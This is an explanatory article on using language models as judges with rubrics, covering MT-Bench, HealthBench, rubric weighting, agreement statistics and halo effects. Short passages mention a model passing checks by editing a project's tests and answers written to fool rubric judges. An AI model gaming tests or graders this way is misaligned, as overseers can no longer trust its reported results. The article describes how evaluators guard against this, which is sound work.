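# Grading Model Answers with Rubrics: Criteria, Explanations, and the Tension between Faithfulness and Informativeness

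## How one model grades another's answer

LLM-as-a-judge is a method in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grades answers written by LLMs. The grading model, or model judge, receives a question, an answer, and a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, sometimes with score levels and weights. It returns a verdict, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a preference for one answer over another, and it usually writes out its reasons. Developers use the verdicts to compare models and to train them.

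A program can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but a question such as how fiscal policy affects unemployment has no key, because two good explanations may not share a sentence. Researchers long scored such texts with BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. Shared words are a poor guide to quality, since "the drug is safe in pregnancy" and "the drug is not safe in pregnancy" differ by one word. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formulas also miss coherence and creativity. In addition, many open questions have no reference text to compare against.

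Model judges spread mainly because human grading of open-ended answers is slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used model judges in healthcare alone, on material such as clinical notes and answers to medical questions.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for using one model to grade another's answer. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, should have learned much of what people like in an answer because they had been trained on human feedback. To test this, they wrote a few prompts that instruct a model to judge answers, along with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from travel writing to mathematics.

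### The MT-Bench prompt

The prompt for grading a single answer is one short paragraph, followed by the question and the answer. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge. The rubric is half a sentence that tells the judge to consider "factors such as" helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must be as objective as possible, giving a short explanation first and then a rating from 1 to 10, in double square brackets so that a program can find it.

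The six factors have no definitions or weights, and there is no description of what earns a 5 or an 8. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a judge may also reward politeness or tidy formatting. Two of the factors, depth and level of detail, concern how much an answer contains, while only accuracy concerns whether it is true. A judge that counted all six equally would therefore lean towards fuller answers, even without any existing bias towards length. The standard version also supplies no evidence, so the judge model can assess accuracy only from what it learned in training.

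The main weakness, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that their study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number, although these are separate dimensions of helpfulness.

### Four qualities that come apart

An answer is accurate if its claims are true, and relevant if they bear on the question. Depth is how far the answer goes into reasons, mechanisms and exceptions; the judge prompt in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) defines it as how detailed and thorough the explanation is. Helpfulness is harder to define. The same prompt defines it as how useful the response would be to a typical user. *EnGRICH* (2026) reprints the judge prompt of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, which instead calls an answer helpful if it correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions. A judge given no definition may take helpfulness to mean either usefulness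 or correctness. Here it means usefulness to the person who asked, which depends on accuracy, relevance, depth and much else, such as clarity.

Suppose someone asks why it is colder in winter, and three answers come back.

The thin answer: "Because the Earth's axis is tilted."

The rich answer reads, "The Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees, so for part of the year your hemisphere leans away from the Sun. Sunlight then arrives at a low angle and spreads over more ground, and the days are short. In the northern winter the Earth is also at its farthest from the Sun, which adds to the cold."

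The stray answer reads, "Winter in the northern hemisphere begins around 21 December. In the southern hemisphere it runs from June to August. The lowest air temperature ever measured at a weather station was −89.2 °C, at Vostok in Antarctica."

The thin answer is true and to the point but explains almost nothing. Most of the rich answer is a good explanation, and its last sentence is false, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. Every sentence of the stray answer is true, and the person who asked still does not know why winter is cold. Which answer is best depends on the weights. With invented but plausible scores out of ten, and with helpfulness and creativity left aside, the order changes as soon as accuracy counts double:

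| Answer | Accuracy | Relevance | Depth | Plain average | Average, accuracy counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Rich, with one error | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Stray | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

A judge using the MT-Bench prompt must make this trade-off itself for every answer, and may make it differently each time. For this reason, some newer rubrics give each question its own weighted list of requirements. Others define a single quality so narrowly that a program could almost compute it. In *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering in companies, relevance is the number of relevant statements divided by the total number of statements, and the prompt warns that superfluous statements may well be correct. The stray answer would score at or near zero. The same rule counts "I don't know" as trivially relevant, so an answer can score high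 on one quality and still be of little use.

People's preferences do not track accuracy very closely either. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a model judge to score answers from 0 to 10 on factual accuracy alone, and told it to ignore style, length and helpfulness. Users had voted between pairs of these answers. In the 67,321 pairs where the accuracy scores differed, the more accurate answer won 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, counting ties as half a win. Noise in the scores must explain some of this weak relationship, since a second judge moved more than half of the middling answers it checked into a higher or lower band. But even with a generous allowance for noise, many votes depended on something other than accuracy.

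### Factuality and faithfulness

"Accurate" is ambiguous in another way, because it can mean either factual or faithful. Factuality is agreement with the world, which in practice means with whatever evidence a checker can find. Faithfulness, also known as grounding, is agreement with the source that the model received or cites. The two can differ when a system gives the model a document and tells it to answer from that, as many do. Suppose the document is a tourist leaflet that misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1899 instead of 1889. A model asked when the tower opened would be faithful but wrong if it answered "1899", and right but unfaithful if it answered "1889".

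Rubrics from 2026 differ on which of these they reward. The scale for passage grounding in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) gives a 5 to an answer that the passage fully supports, a 3 to one that mixes the passage with outside knowledge, and a 1 to one that contradicts the passage. "1889" would get a 1. The factuality scale in *RIT-RAG* (2026), a paper on searching large document collections, gives its top mark only to answers whose facts are all accurate and verifiable, so there "1899" would lose marks instead. The two scales mostly agree when the source is sound, which is why people so often treat the words as synonyms. They disagree when the source is wrong, out of date or missing the relevant fact, and a model that adds a true and useful fact from memory then loses marks for faithfulness.

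### Scores, comparisons and win rates

In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues' pairwise prompt lists the same six undefined factors and includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers. The researchers also tried reference-guided grading, in which the judge sees a model solution next to the answer. On a small set of mathematics questions, this reduced how often GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct from 70% to 15%.

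Scoring each answer on its own takes fewer judgments than comparing answers in pairs. With *n* models, each question needs *n* scores or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so six models need 6 scores or 15 comparisons, and twenty need 20 or 190. But a single score has no fixed meaning. One judge model may give a 7 to an answer that another gives an 8, and two good answers that differ slightly can get the same score. Pairwise comparison picks up those differences, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases, and the other two judges they tried did so less than half the time. They dealt with this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer won twice. The two formats can also disagree. Li and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that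 a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them side by side.

A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's win rate over all its opponents. Arena-Hard instead compares every model with one fixed reference model. A new model then needs only one comparison per question, or two if the judge sees the answers in both orders. A win rate of 50% means the model is level with the reference. Ties usually count as half a win, and some benchmarks give extra credit for a clear victory.

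A judge's overall score can stay nearly the same even when many of its verdicts on individual questions change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard questions three times with the same setup. The overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the questions moved between win, tie and loss from one run to another. When Yorke replaced the criteria with a set that puts accuracy first, the overall score moved by half a point, while 26.9% of the questions changed outcome, more than unchanged repeats would explain.

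### Agreement with human graders

The usual argument for trusting a model judge is that it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, and the human graders agreed with one another 81% of the time. People still repeat the claim, based on this study, that model judges agree with humans over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with one another.

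The figure is from 2023 and leaves out ties, including cases where GPT-4's preference changed when the answers swapped places. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and to 63% between people. GPT-4 and the human both had a clear preference in only 859 of 1,343 pairs of votes, about 64%. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were, rising from 70% for closely matched models, where a developer most needs a judge, to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

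Two graders who choose at random will still agree half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, a model judge and two people marked answers against the same criteria. The judge matched one of the people on 89.5% of items, but kappa was only 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement. The two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of items, with a kappa of 0.82. Graders agree less often on numeric scores. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, pairs of human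 raters gave exactly the same score about half the time and came within one point about four times in five.

Whether judges match people also depends on which people they are compared with, and how. Researchers often measure a judge against the median of several human ratings, but measure humans against each other. This favors the judge, because the median is less noisy than any one rater and so easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this advantage by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the rest. On three software tasks, such as rating summaries of code, the best judges from the original studies fell short of the held-out human overall, and three leading models of 2026 brought no consistent gain. This objection doesn't apply to the 2023 study, which compared GPT-4 with individual people,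 and rating code summaries is a different job from choosing between chatbot answers. Even so, an agreement percentage from one task doesn't establish that judges match humans on another.

The factor list has stayed in use after the models it was written for were replaced. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) uses the MT-Bench prompt, with all six factors, as the default for grading open-ended answers. Subasic, Levert and colleagues also reworded the prompt four times without changing its meaning and gave all five versions to five judge models. Agreement between the versions averaged 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, compared with 0.89 when they repeated unchanged prompts from across their study. Fleiss' kappa is a strict measure on a ten-point scale because it counts a 7 and an 8 as disagreement. The rewording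 hardly changed the ranking of the graded models, but it did affect the marks on individual answers. Other 2026 prompts keep the wording and change the list. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) keeps helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and tells the judge that it need not consider depth or level of detail. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) has the judge grade one named criterion at a time and write out its reasoning before giving the score.

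Each of these changes is a guess about what was wrong with the original half-sentence, and they raise three questions. How should an author write criteria so that a judge grades the quality the author had in mind? How does the explanation affect the score that follows it? If a model must make only claims it can support, do its answers become less helpful, or do they only seem less helpful to the people and models that grade them?

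## How a rubric for grading answers is written

A rubric writer first chooses between qualities that any good answer should have, such as accuracy and depth, and requirements specific to one question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three degrees of detail. A holistic rubric, such as the half-sentence in the MT-Bench prompt, leads to one overall judgment. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each quality. An atomic rubric consists of short statements that are true or false of the answer, such as "mentions that the Earth's axis is tilted".

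### Broad qualities or specific requirements

*BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), uses an analytic rubric. A model judge scores each exam solution out of 100 points on ten qualities, using an expert's solution for reference. The qualities include whether the result is correct, whether the answer finds all the legal issues, and how well it applies the law to the facts. The main advantage of such broad qualities is that they only have to be written once, and this rubric serves 596 cases. Seven of the qualities carry 90 of the 100 points, and ranking the 12 tested systems on those seven alone gave the same order as ranking them on all ten.

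*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a broad rubric can miss. A shop requires customers to return electronics within 30 days, but a chatbot invents a 60-day limit. The answer is fluent, and a judge told to look for something "helpful, factual, and clear" may well give it a high score. An item such as "says that the limit for electronics is 30 days" makes the error hard to overlook, but somebody has to write it for that one question.

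*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives rules for writing rubric items. Each item should cover one thing, because an answer that gets only half of a combined item right has no correct verdict. An item that requires an answer both to name George Washington as the first U.S. president and to give his two terms in office should therefore be split in two. Each item should also contain the fact it tests. For example, it should read "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital city of Canada." The rules also exclude vague demands such as "the response must be accurate." *Rubricon* (2026), a system in which a model drafts and refines rubrics, has a further rule that items should reward the right result rather than one particular way of reaching it.

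Under these rules, the judge only has to check whether the answer contains the named fact, so it can grade a question about the capital of Canada without relying on its own knowledge. This is easier than the task in the MT-Bench prompt. Whoever writes the item is now responsible for its accuracy, and a mistake in it will cause the judge to mark right answers as wrong.

Splitting a rubric into small items also has a drawback. Chen, Han and colleagues report Zhang's (2026) finding that, on tasks where completeness matters most, judges that gave one overall verdict from a detailed rubric did better than judges that went item by item. A large omission is harder to notice when the judge looks at one fragment at a time.

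### Described levels or yes/no items

A broad quality needs a scale, and the numbers on the scale need a meaning. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) attached a description to each score from 1 to 5. Take the question "Why is the sky blue at noon and red at sunset?" Air scatters short wavelengths such as blue more than long ones such as red, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky. At sunset the light crosses much more air and loses most of its blue on the way. A rubric for depth in the style of Prometheus might read:

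- 1: gives no cause.
- 2: names scattering but does not explain it.
- 3: explains one of the two colors.
- 4: explains both colors.
- 5: explains both colors and says why the sky is not violet, although violet light has an even shorter wavelength.

The judge also receives a reference answer that deserves a 5, so it can compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. It writes feedback before giving a score. Kim and colleagues trained a model to grade this way. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and, for each instruction, an answer at every score level with matching feedback. Kim and colleagues tried to keep the answers about the same length across score levels so that their model would not learn to score longer answers higher.

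The trained model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897 on 45 rubrics, against 0.882 for GPT-4. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that always scored one point too high would still have a correlation of 1. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer model, GPT-OSS-120B, with Prometheus-style prompts on four datasets with reference scores from 1 to 5. The model matched the reference score exactly in only 33% to 44% of cases and came within one point in 74% to 84%.

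One likely reason is that real answers do not meet the levels in order. An answer that explains why the sky is blue at noon and why it isn't violet, but never mentions sunset, fits level 3 and half of level 5, so two judges may give it different scores. Yes/no items avoid this problem because the judge scores each part of the answer separately. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of mixed reasoning tasks, compromises by keeping small separate items but allowing partial credit on each.

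### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses yes/no items throughout. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. According to Chen, Han and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, or about ten per conversation. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme. Every criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a negative criterion describes a fault. Each one also belongs to one of five axes, which let developers see where a model gains and loses points:

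- Accuracy: the answer is correct by current medical knowledge and signals uncertainty where the evidence is unclear.
- Completeness: it leaves out no important step, risk or next action.
- Context awareness: it suits the user's role and region, and seeks missing details when it needs them.
- Communication quality: it is clear, well organized and at the right technical level.
- Instruction following: it does what the user asked, for example in the requested format.

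Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above some search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content that the answer should avoid. Each answer had between 2 and 48 criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers using HealthBench's own prompt, with a separate request for each criterion, which removes one way that the score on one criterion can affect the score on another.

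To check this grader against physicians, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report a macro F1 of 0.709 for the grader. F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of this score for "met" and the equivalent score for "not met". It is used because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time, yet its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

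*Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the measurement on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. Physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases, so that score has to be compared with how well they agree among themselves. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of building medical models, physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues, and a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 against the physicians. Model graders therefore match physicians about as well as physicians match each other, but the test covers only the 34 consensus criteria and leaves out the conversation-specific ones, which make up most of the benchmark.

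*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, helps fill this gap. Two physicians judged each criterion and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.512. Their total scores for each case, out of a maximum of 1, differed by 0.235 on average. Splitting a judgment into a dozen yes/no items therefore does not make it objective, even when both graders are physicians.

Better wording of criteria would probably reduce disagreement between graders only slightly. Borgohain and Mariathas found that criteria with more evaluative language led to slightly more disagreement, but that the wording features they measured explained about 1% of it. Gaps in the conversation mattered more. When the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high as in cases without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. When graders disagree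 on an item, its author may do better to clarify the question or add context than to reword the criterion.

### Weights and penalties

HealthBench turns the verdicts into a score with one division:

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

Suppose the rubric for the sky question has four items. An answer earns 5 points for saying that short wavelengths scatter more, 3 for mentioning that sunlight takes a longer path through the air at sunset, and 2 for explaining why the sky is not violet. It loses 4 points if it says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, a common mistake. The positive points add up to 10.

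| Answer | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering only | +5 | 0.5 |
| Scattering and longer path | +5, +3 | 0.8 |
| Scattering and longer path, plus the false claim | +5, +3, −4 | 0.4 |
| All three points, plus the false claim | +5, +3, +2, −4 | 0.6 |

Without the penalty item, the third answer would score 0.8, the same as the second, despite its false claim. With the penalty, it scores lower than the short, correct answer in the first row. The fourth answer makes the same false claim but still scores higher than the short one, because its two extra details add 5 points and the error subtracts only 4. The weights determine how much extra detail can offset an error. If the author raised the penalty to 6, the fourth answer would drop to 0.4, below the short one.

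A penalty also works only for errors that the rubric's writer foresaw. An answer claiming that the sunset is red because the Sun cools in the evening would lose no points under this rubric. A longer answer has more room for unforeseen errors but also more chances to earn points, so a rubric that mostly lists things to include favors long answers. HealthBench counters this with many criteria about content to avoid, though no rubric can cover every mistake.

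Ravichandran and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A clinician writes that a hemophilia patient is still bleeding and losing blood pressure. The answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids, but misses 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor and 10 for an immediate instruction to call for help. It also meets a negative criterion, worth −10, for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Its total on these four criteria is −3 out of a possible 25. Omitting the call for help makes a difference of 20 points, because the answer misses 10 points and also takes a 10-point penalty. A rubric writer should pair criteria this way only if the omission is meant to count that much.

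In Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the formula, a negative score then becomes 0, so further errors don't lower the score of an answer already at 0. *JHealthBench-L* computes its case scores without this step, so a worse answer still gets a lower score.

Some faults are too serious for an answer's other merits to offset. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, each task has criteria whose weights sum to 1, along with two kinds of rule outside that sum. A "blocker" is a criterion that a solution must pass to get full credit. A "gate" has no weight, but a solution that violates one scores zero. One gate forbids the model from changing the project's existing tests, since it could otherwise pass them by editing them. A medical rubric could similarly give zero to any answer that recommends a dangerous dose.

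### Who writes the items

Physicians' time is expensive, and Chen, Han and colleagues name cost as the basic limit on expert-written rubrics. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote most of the rubrics for Prometheus. Models can now draft rubrics from the question, source documents, or examples of good and bad answers, and experts can correct the drafts. Chen, Han and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a model drafts the rubric, experts revise it once, and model judges then apply it to many answers.

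*CDRRM*, by Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. A model first analyzes both answers and must back each observation with a passage from the text. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference. Liu and colleagues keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. They wanted short rubrics because existing automatically generated ones seemed to contain unnecessary criteria. Most examples in the dataset they examined had at least seven criteria, and when they deleted a few at random and retrained a model on the rest, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%.

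This method finds how two answers differ, but that difference may not be what makes one of them true. The study of personalization found that users' votes are only loosely related to accuracy, so criteria learned from those votes will also include whatever else users liked. The rubric writer in *CDRRM* also sees both answers before writing the criteria and can tailor the criteria to them, whereas a physician writing for HealthBench has to say in advance what a good answer contains.

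Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing general-purpose rubrics on four collections of human preferences. No method was best on every measure. They also tested how easily each rubric could be fooled. One model wrote answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, a judge scored them, and a third model checked whether the high scores were undeserved. The rubrics that produced the most agreement between judges were not the hardest to fool, since judges can agree on the same mistaken reading. Rewriting the weak criteria, for instance by adding a maximum score or a clause on what not to reward, cut the share of attempts that fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%.

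#### Missing criteria

A judge cannot penalize an answer for leaving out something that the rubric also leaves out. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured how much of an expert's rubric a model can reconstruct. The tasks came from due diligence, the checking of contracts and accounts before one company buys another or signs a large deal. For each task, a lawyer's rubric listed between 58 and 73 criteria. One criterion, for example, required the summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million. The model was given the instructions and the documents but not the rubric.

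Karkehabadi and colleagues had the model search the documents in five ways, such as clause by clause or by following one company's name from file to file. This produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task on four test tasks, and the candidates covered 87.6% of the expert criteria. During development, adding a new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates in the old ways raised it by at most 1.5.

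Grading with 400 criteria is impractical, so the next step was to pick the best 60 without looking at the expert rubric. Those 60 covered only 34.9% of it. Picking 60 with the expert rubric as a guide matched the pool's full coverage of 87.6%, so the missing criteria were in the pool but ranked too low to be selected.

The ranking method was partly responsible. It favored candidates that resembled many others, on the theory that a frequently repeated requirement is probably important. This tends to select several versions of the same requirement and leave out rare ones. Having a model prune the list instead produced a worse set. A single request for a whole rubric covered 78% of the expert criteria on average across the three types of task, so the low figure for the 60 items doesn't show what models can write in general. There were also only four test tasks, and a model decided which criteria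 matched. Still, an expert could easily take over the selection step, which was the one that failed, because choosing criteria from a list takes less time than writing them.

*Rubricon* addresses the same gap but starts with a rubric, an answer written to exploit it, and a list of the problems in that answer. A model then adds a criterion for each problem that is concrete, relevant and not yet covered by the rubric. Such problems include a missing threshold or safety warning, but not matters of style.

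### Criteria that depend on one another

Guidelines such as those in *GIM* call for independent items, so that the verdict on one does not affect another. The subject matter often makes this impossible. In the sky example, the longer path at sunset explains the red color only if the reader knows that air scatters blue light more. An answer that says only "sunlight crosses more air in the evening" does not explain the red color, but it still gets 3 points out of 10.

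Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, study this problem in training, where a model learns to produce whatever earns points. Penalties can go wrong in the same way, for example when an answer loses points for a missing medical disclaimer although it gave no medical advice. The obvious remedy is a hard gate, which gives no credit for the second item unless the answer meets the first. Lv and colleagues instead reduce the credit gradually. For a criterion with one prerequisite,

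credit = *p* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *λ*)

where *p* is the judge's estimate that the answer meets the criterion, *q* is the estimate for the prerequisite, and *λ* is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. They set *λ* to 0.6 for a weak dependence, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where the criterion applies only if the first one holds.

With a strong dependence, the answer about the evening air would score 0.06 instead of 0.3, and a hard gate would give it 0. The difference between a strong dependence and a hard gate matters when the judge is unsure. If the judge estimates a 70% chance that the answer explains scattering, the second item keeps 76% of its credit under a strong dependence, while a hard gate would keep all or none of it.

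Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each method and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. With the plain sum, the average scores were 66.4 and 66.6. Hard gates lowered them to 64.0 and 64.1, and the gradual method raised them to 72.6 and 73.9. Hard gates probably did worse because judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes every point that depends on it. This risk is lower for the gates in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* because a program can check most of their conditions.

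An author can also write such rules into the prompt, for example that an unsafe answer may score no more than 2, but the judge must then apply the rule and do the arithmetic itself. Chen, Mu and colleagues instead have a model translate the rubric into a small program of averages, caps and vetoes before the judge receives any answer. The judge only gives a verdict on each criterion, and the program combines the verdicts. Compared with Prometheus-style prompts, this raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43.3% to 50.1% on a dataset about truthfulness and from 39.0% to 43.8% on one about helpfulness. On the other two datasets the gain was one point or less, and for the relevance of summaries the correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

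### Wording that predicts the verdict

A verdict should depend on the answer being graded, so Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether verdicts can be predicted without seeing the answer. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade answers with the HealthBench rubrics, then trained a second program to predict the model's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The program did better than chance, scoring above 0.8 on some measures, and it also worked on a set of rubrics for research questions.

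This is less of a problem than it seems, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. Few answers will give an exact dose, and most will recommend seeing a doctor, so even a perfect judge's verdicts should be partly predictable from the text of the criterion. Physicians' verdicts show the same pattern. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in these verdicts, and the physician for 2.4%.

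Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments that hold difficulty fixed. In the first, another small model wrote two answers for the same criterion, one to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the expected direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The second experiment kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. The judge often gave the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite, so in those cases the verdict did not depend on what the criterion required.

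These figures are better evidence about small judges than about rubrics. The judge has about 7 billion parameters, and so does the model that wrote the altered answers and criteria, some of which may not have been altered as intended despite manual checks. If GPT-4.1 behaved this way, its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria would be hard to explain. Still, anyone who writes a rubric can easily run the same test by reversing a sample of the criteria and counting how many verdicts reverse too.

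### Scores tied to evidence

One remedy for a judge that does not read the answer is to make it quote the answer. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, do this in a system called RULERS, which grades in three steps. First, a model turns the written rubric into a checklist that stays fixed for every text in the task. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages from the text, and a program checks the citations where it can. Finally, a statistical formula converts the marks into a score on the scale human graders use. Because a judge may be stricter or more lenient than human graders, Hong and colleagues calibrate the formula by fitting it to 200 texts that people had already scored.

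Hong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for numeric scores in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The first column shows agreement for the scores the judge gives after reading the rubric, and the second shows agreement after those scores are calibrated on the same 200 texts.

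| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS without citations | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The full system agrees with people much better than a direct score does, especially on essays. With two Llama models as judges, however, a simpler checklist method agreed better with people on the summaries than the full system did. Calibration explains part of the gain over a direct score, and perhaps more than the second column suggests, because the formula in RULERS can use separate marks for several qualities, while a direct score gives it only one number to adjust.

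The citations themselves add between 0.02 and 0.05, about the size of the margins of error. Their clearer benefit is that a person who doubts a mark can look up the passage behind it. But the passages come from the answer being graded, so they show that it makes a claim, such as that the sky reflects the sea, and not that the claim is true.

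## Whether judges score the criteria independently

Separate scores for accuracy and depth are useful only if they measure different things. Chen, Han and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a rubric, whose criteria should be "mutually independent units." But a judge may give a fluent answer a high accuracy score simply because it is fluent. If fluency affects the other criteria in the same way, four separate scores all reflect the same impression.

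Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after army officers had rated their men separately on qualities such as intelligence, physique and leadership. The ratings were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be.

### Why a high correlation is not proof

Correlating a judge's scores on two criteria is an obvious but imperfect test of independence, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several model judges, uses this tendency. An incoherent summary is often less relevant too, so a rating of one quality is evidence about the other. The correlation also depends on which answers are in the sample. Adding some terrible answers will raise it, because they score badly on everything.

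Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, report some of the highest correlations between criteria. Four model judges compared answers to the Arena-Hard questions with a reference model's answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria, scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. They conclude that the judges could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

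That figure probably overstates the problem, because it still includes real differences in overall quality. The answers came from models as unequal as GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do badly on almost any criterion. The rubric also links correctness and conciseness, since its descriptions of both include the note that short answers typically score higher.

Feuer and colleagues also tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its five separate scores. The scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Some of this is expected, because the prompt has the judge weight the criteria differently for each question, and 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's verdicts were unreadable and counted as ties. Even so, separate scores that predict the overall verdict this badly do not explain it.

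### Taking out overall quality

To tell a halo effect from all-round quality, researchers use all the judges' scores to estimate each answer's overall quality. A statistical model then predicts each score from this estimate, the judge's strictness, and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge's residuals on accuracy and depth rise and fall together, the judge is marking particular answers up or down on both criteria by more than the answers' overall quality explains. The correlation between these residuals is called the residual correlation, or residual halo.

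In this invented example, each cell gives accuracy first and depth second:

| Answer | Predicted scores | Judge A | Judge A's residuals | Judge B | Judge B's residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 7 | 9, 8 | +1, +1 | 9, 6 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | 6, 5 | 5, 4 | −1, −1 | 5, 4 | −1, −1 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | +1, +1 | 5, 4 | +1, +1 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | −1, −1 | 2, 3 | −1, +1 |

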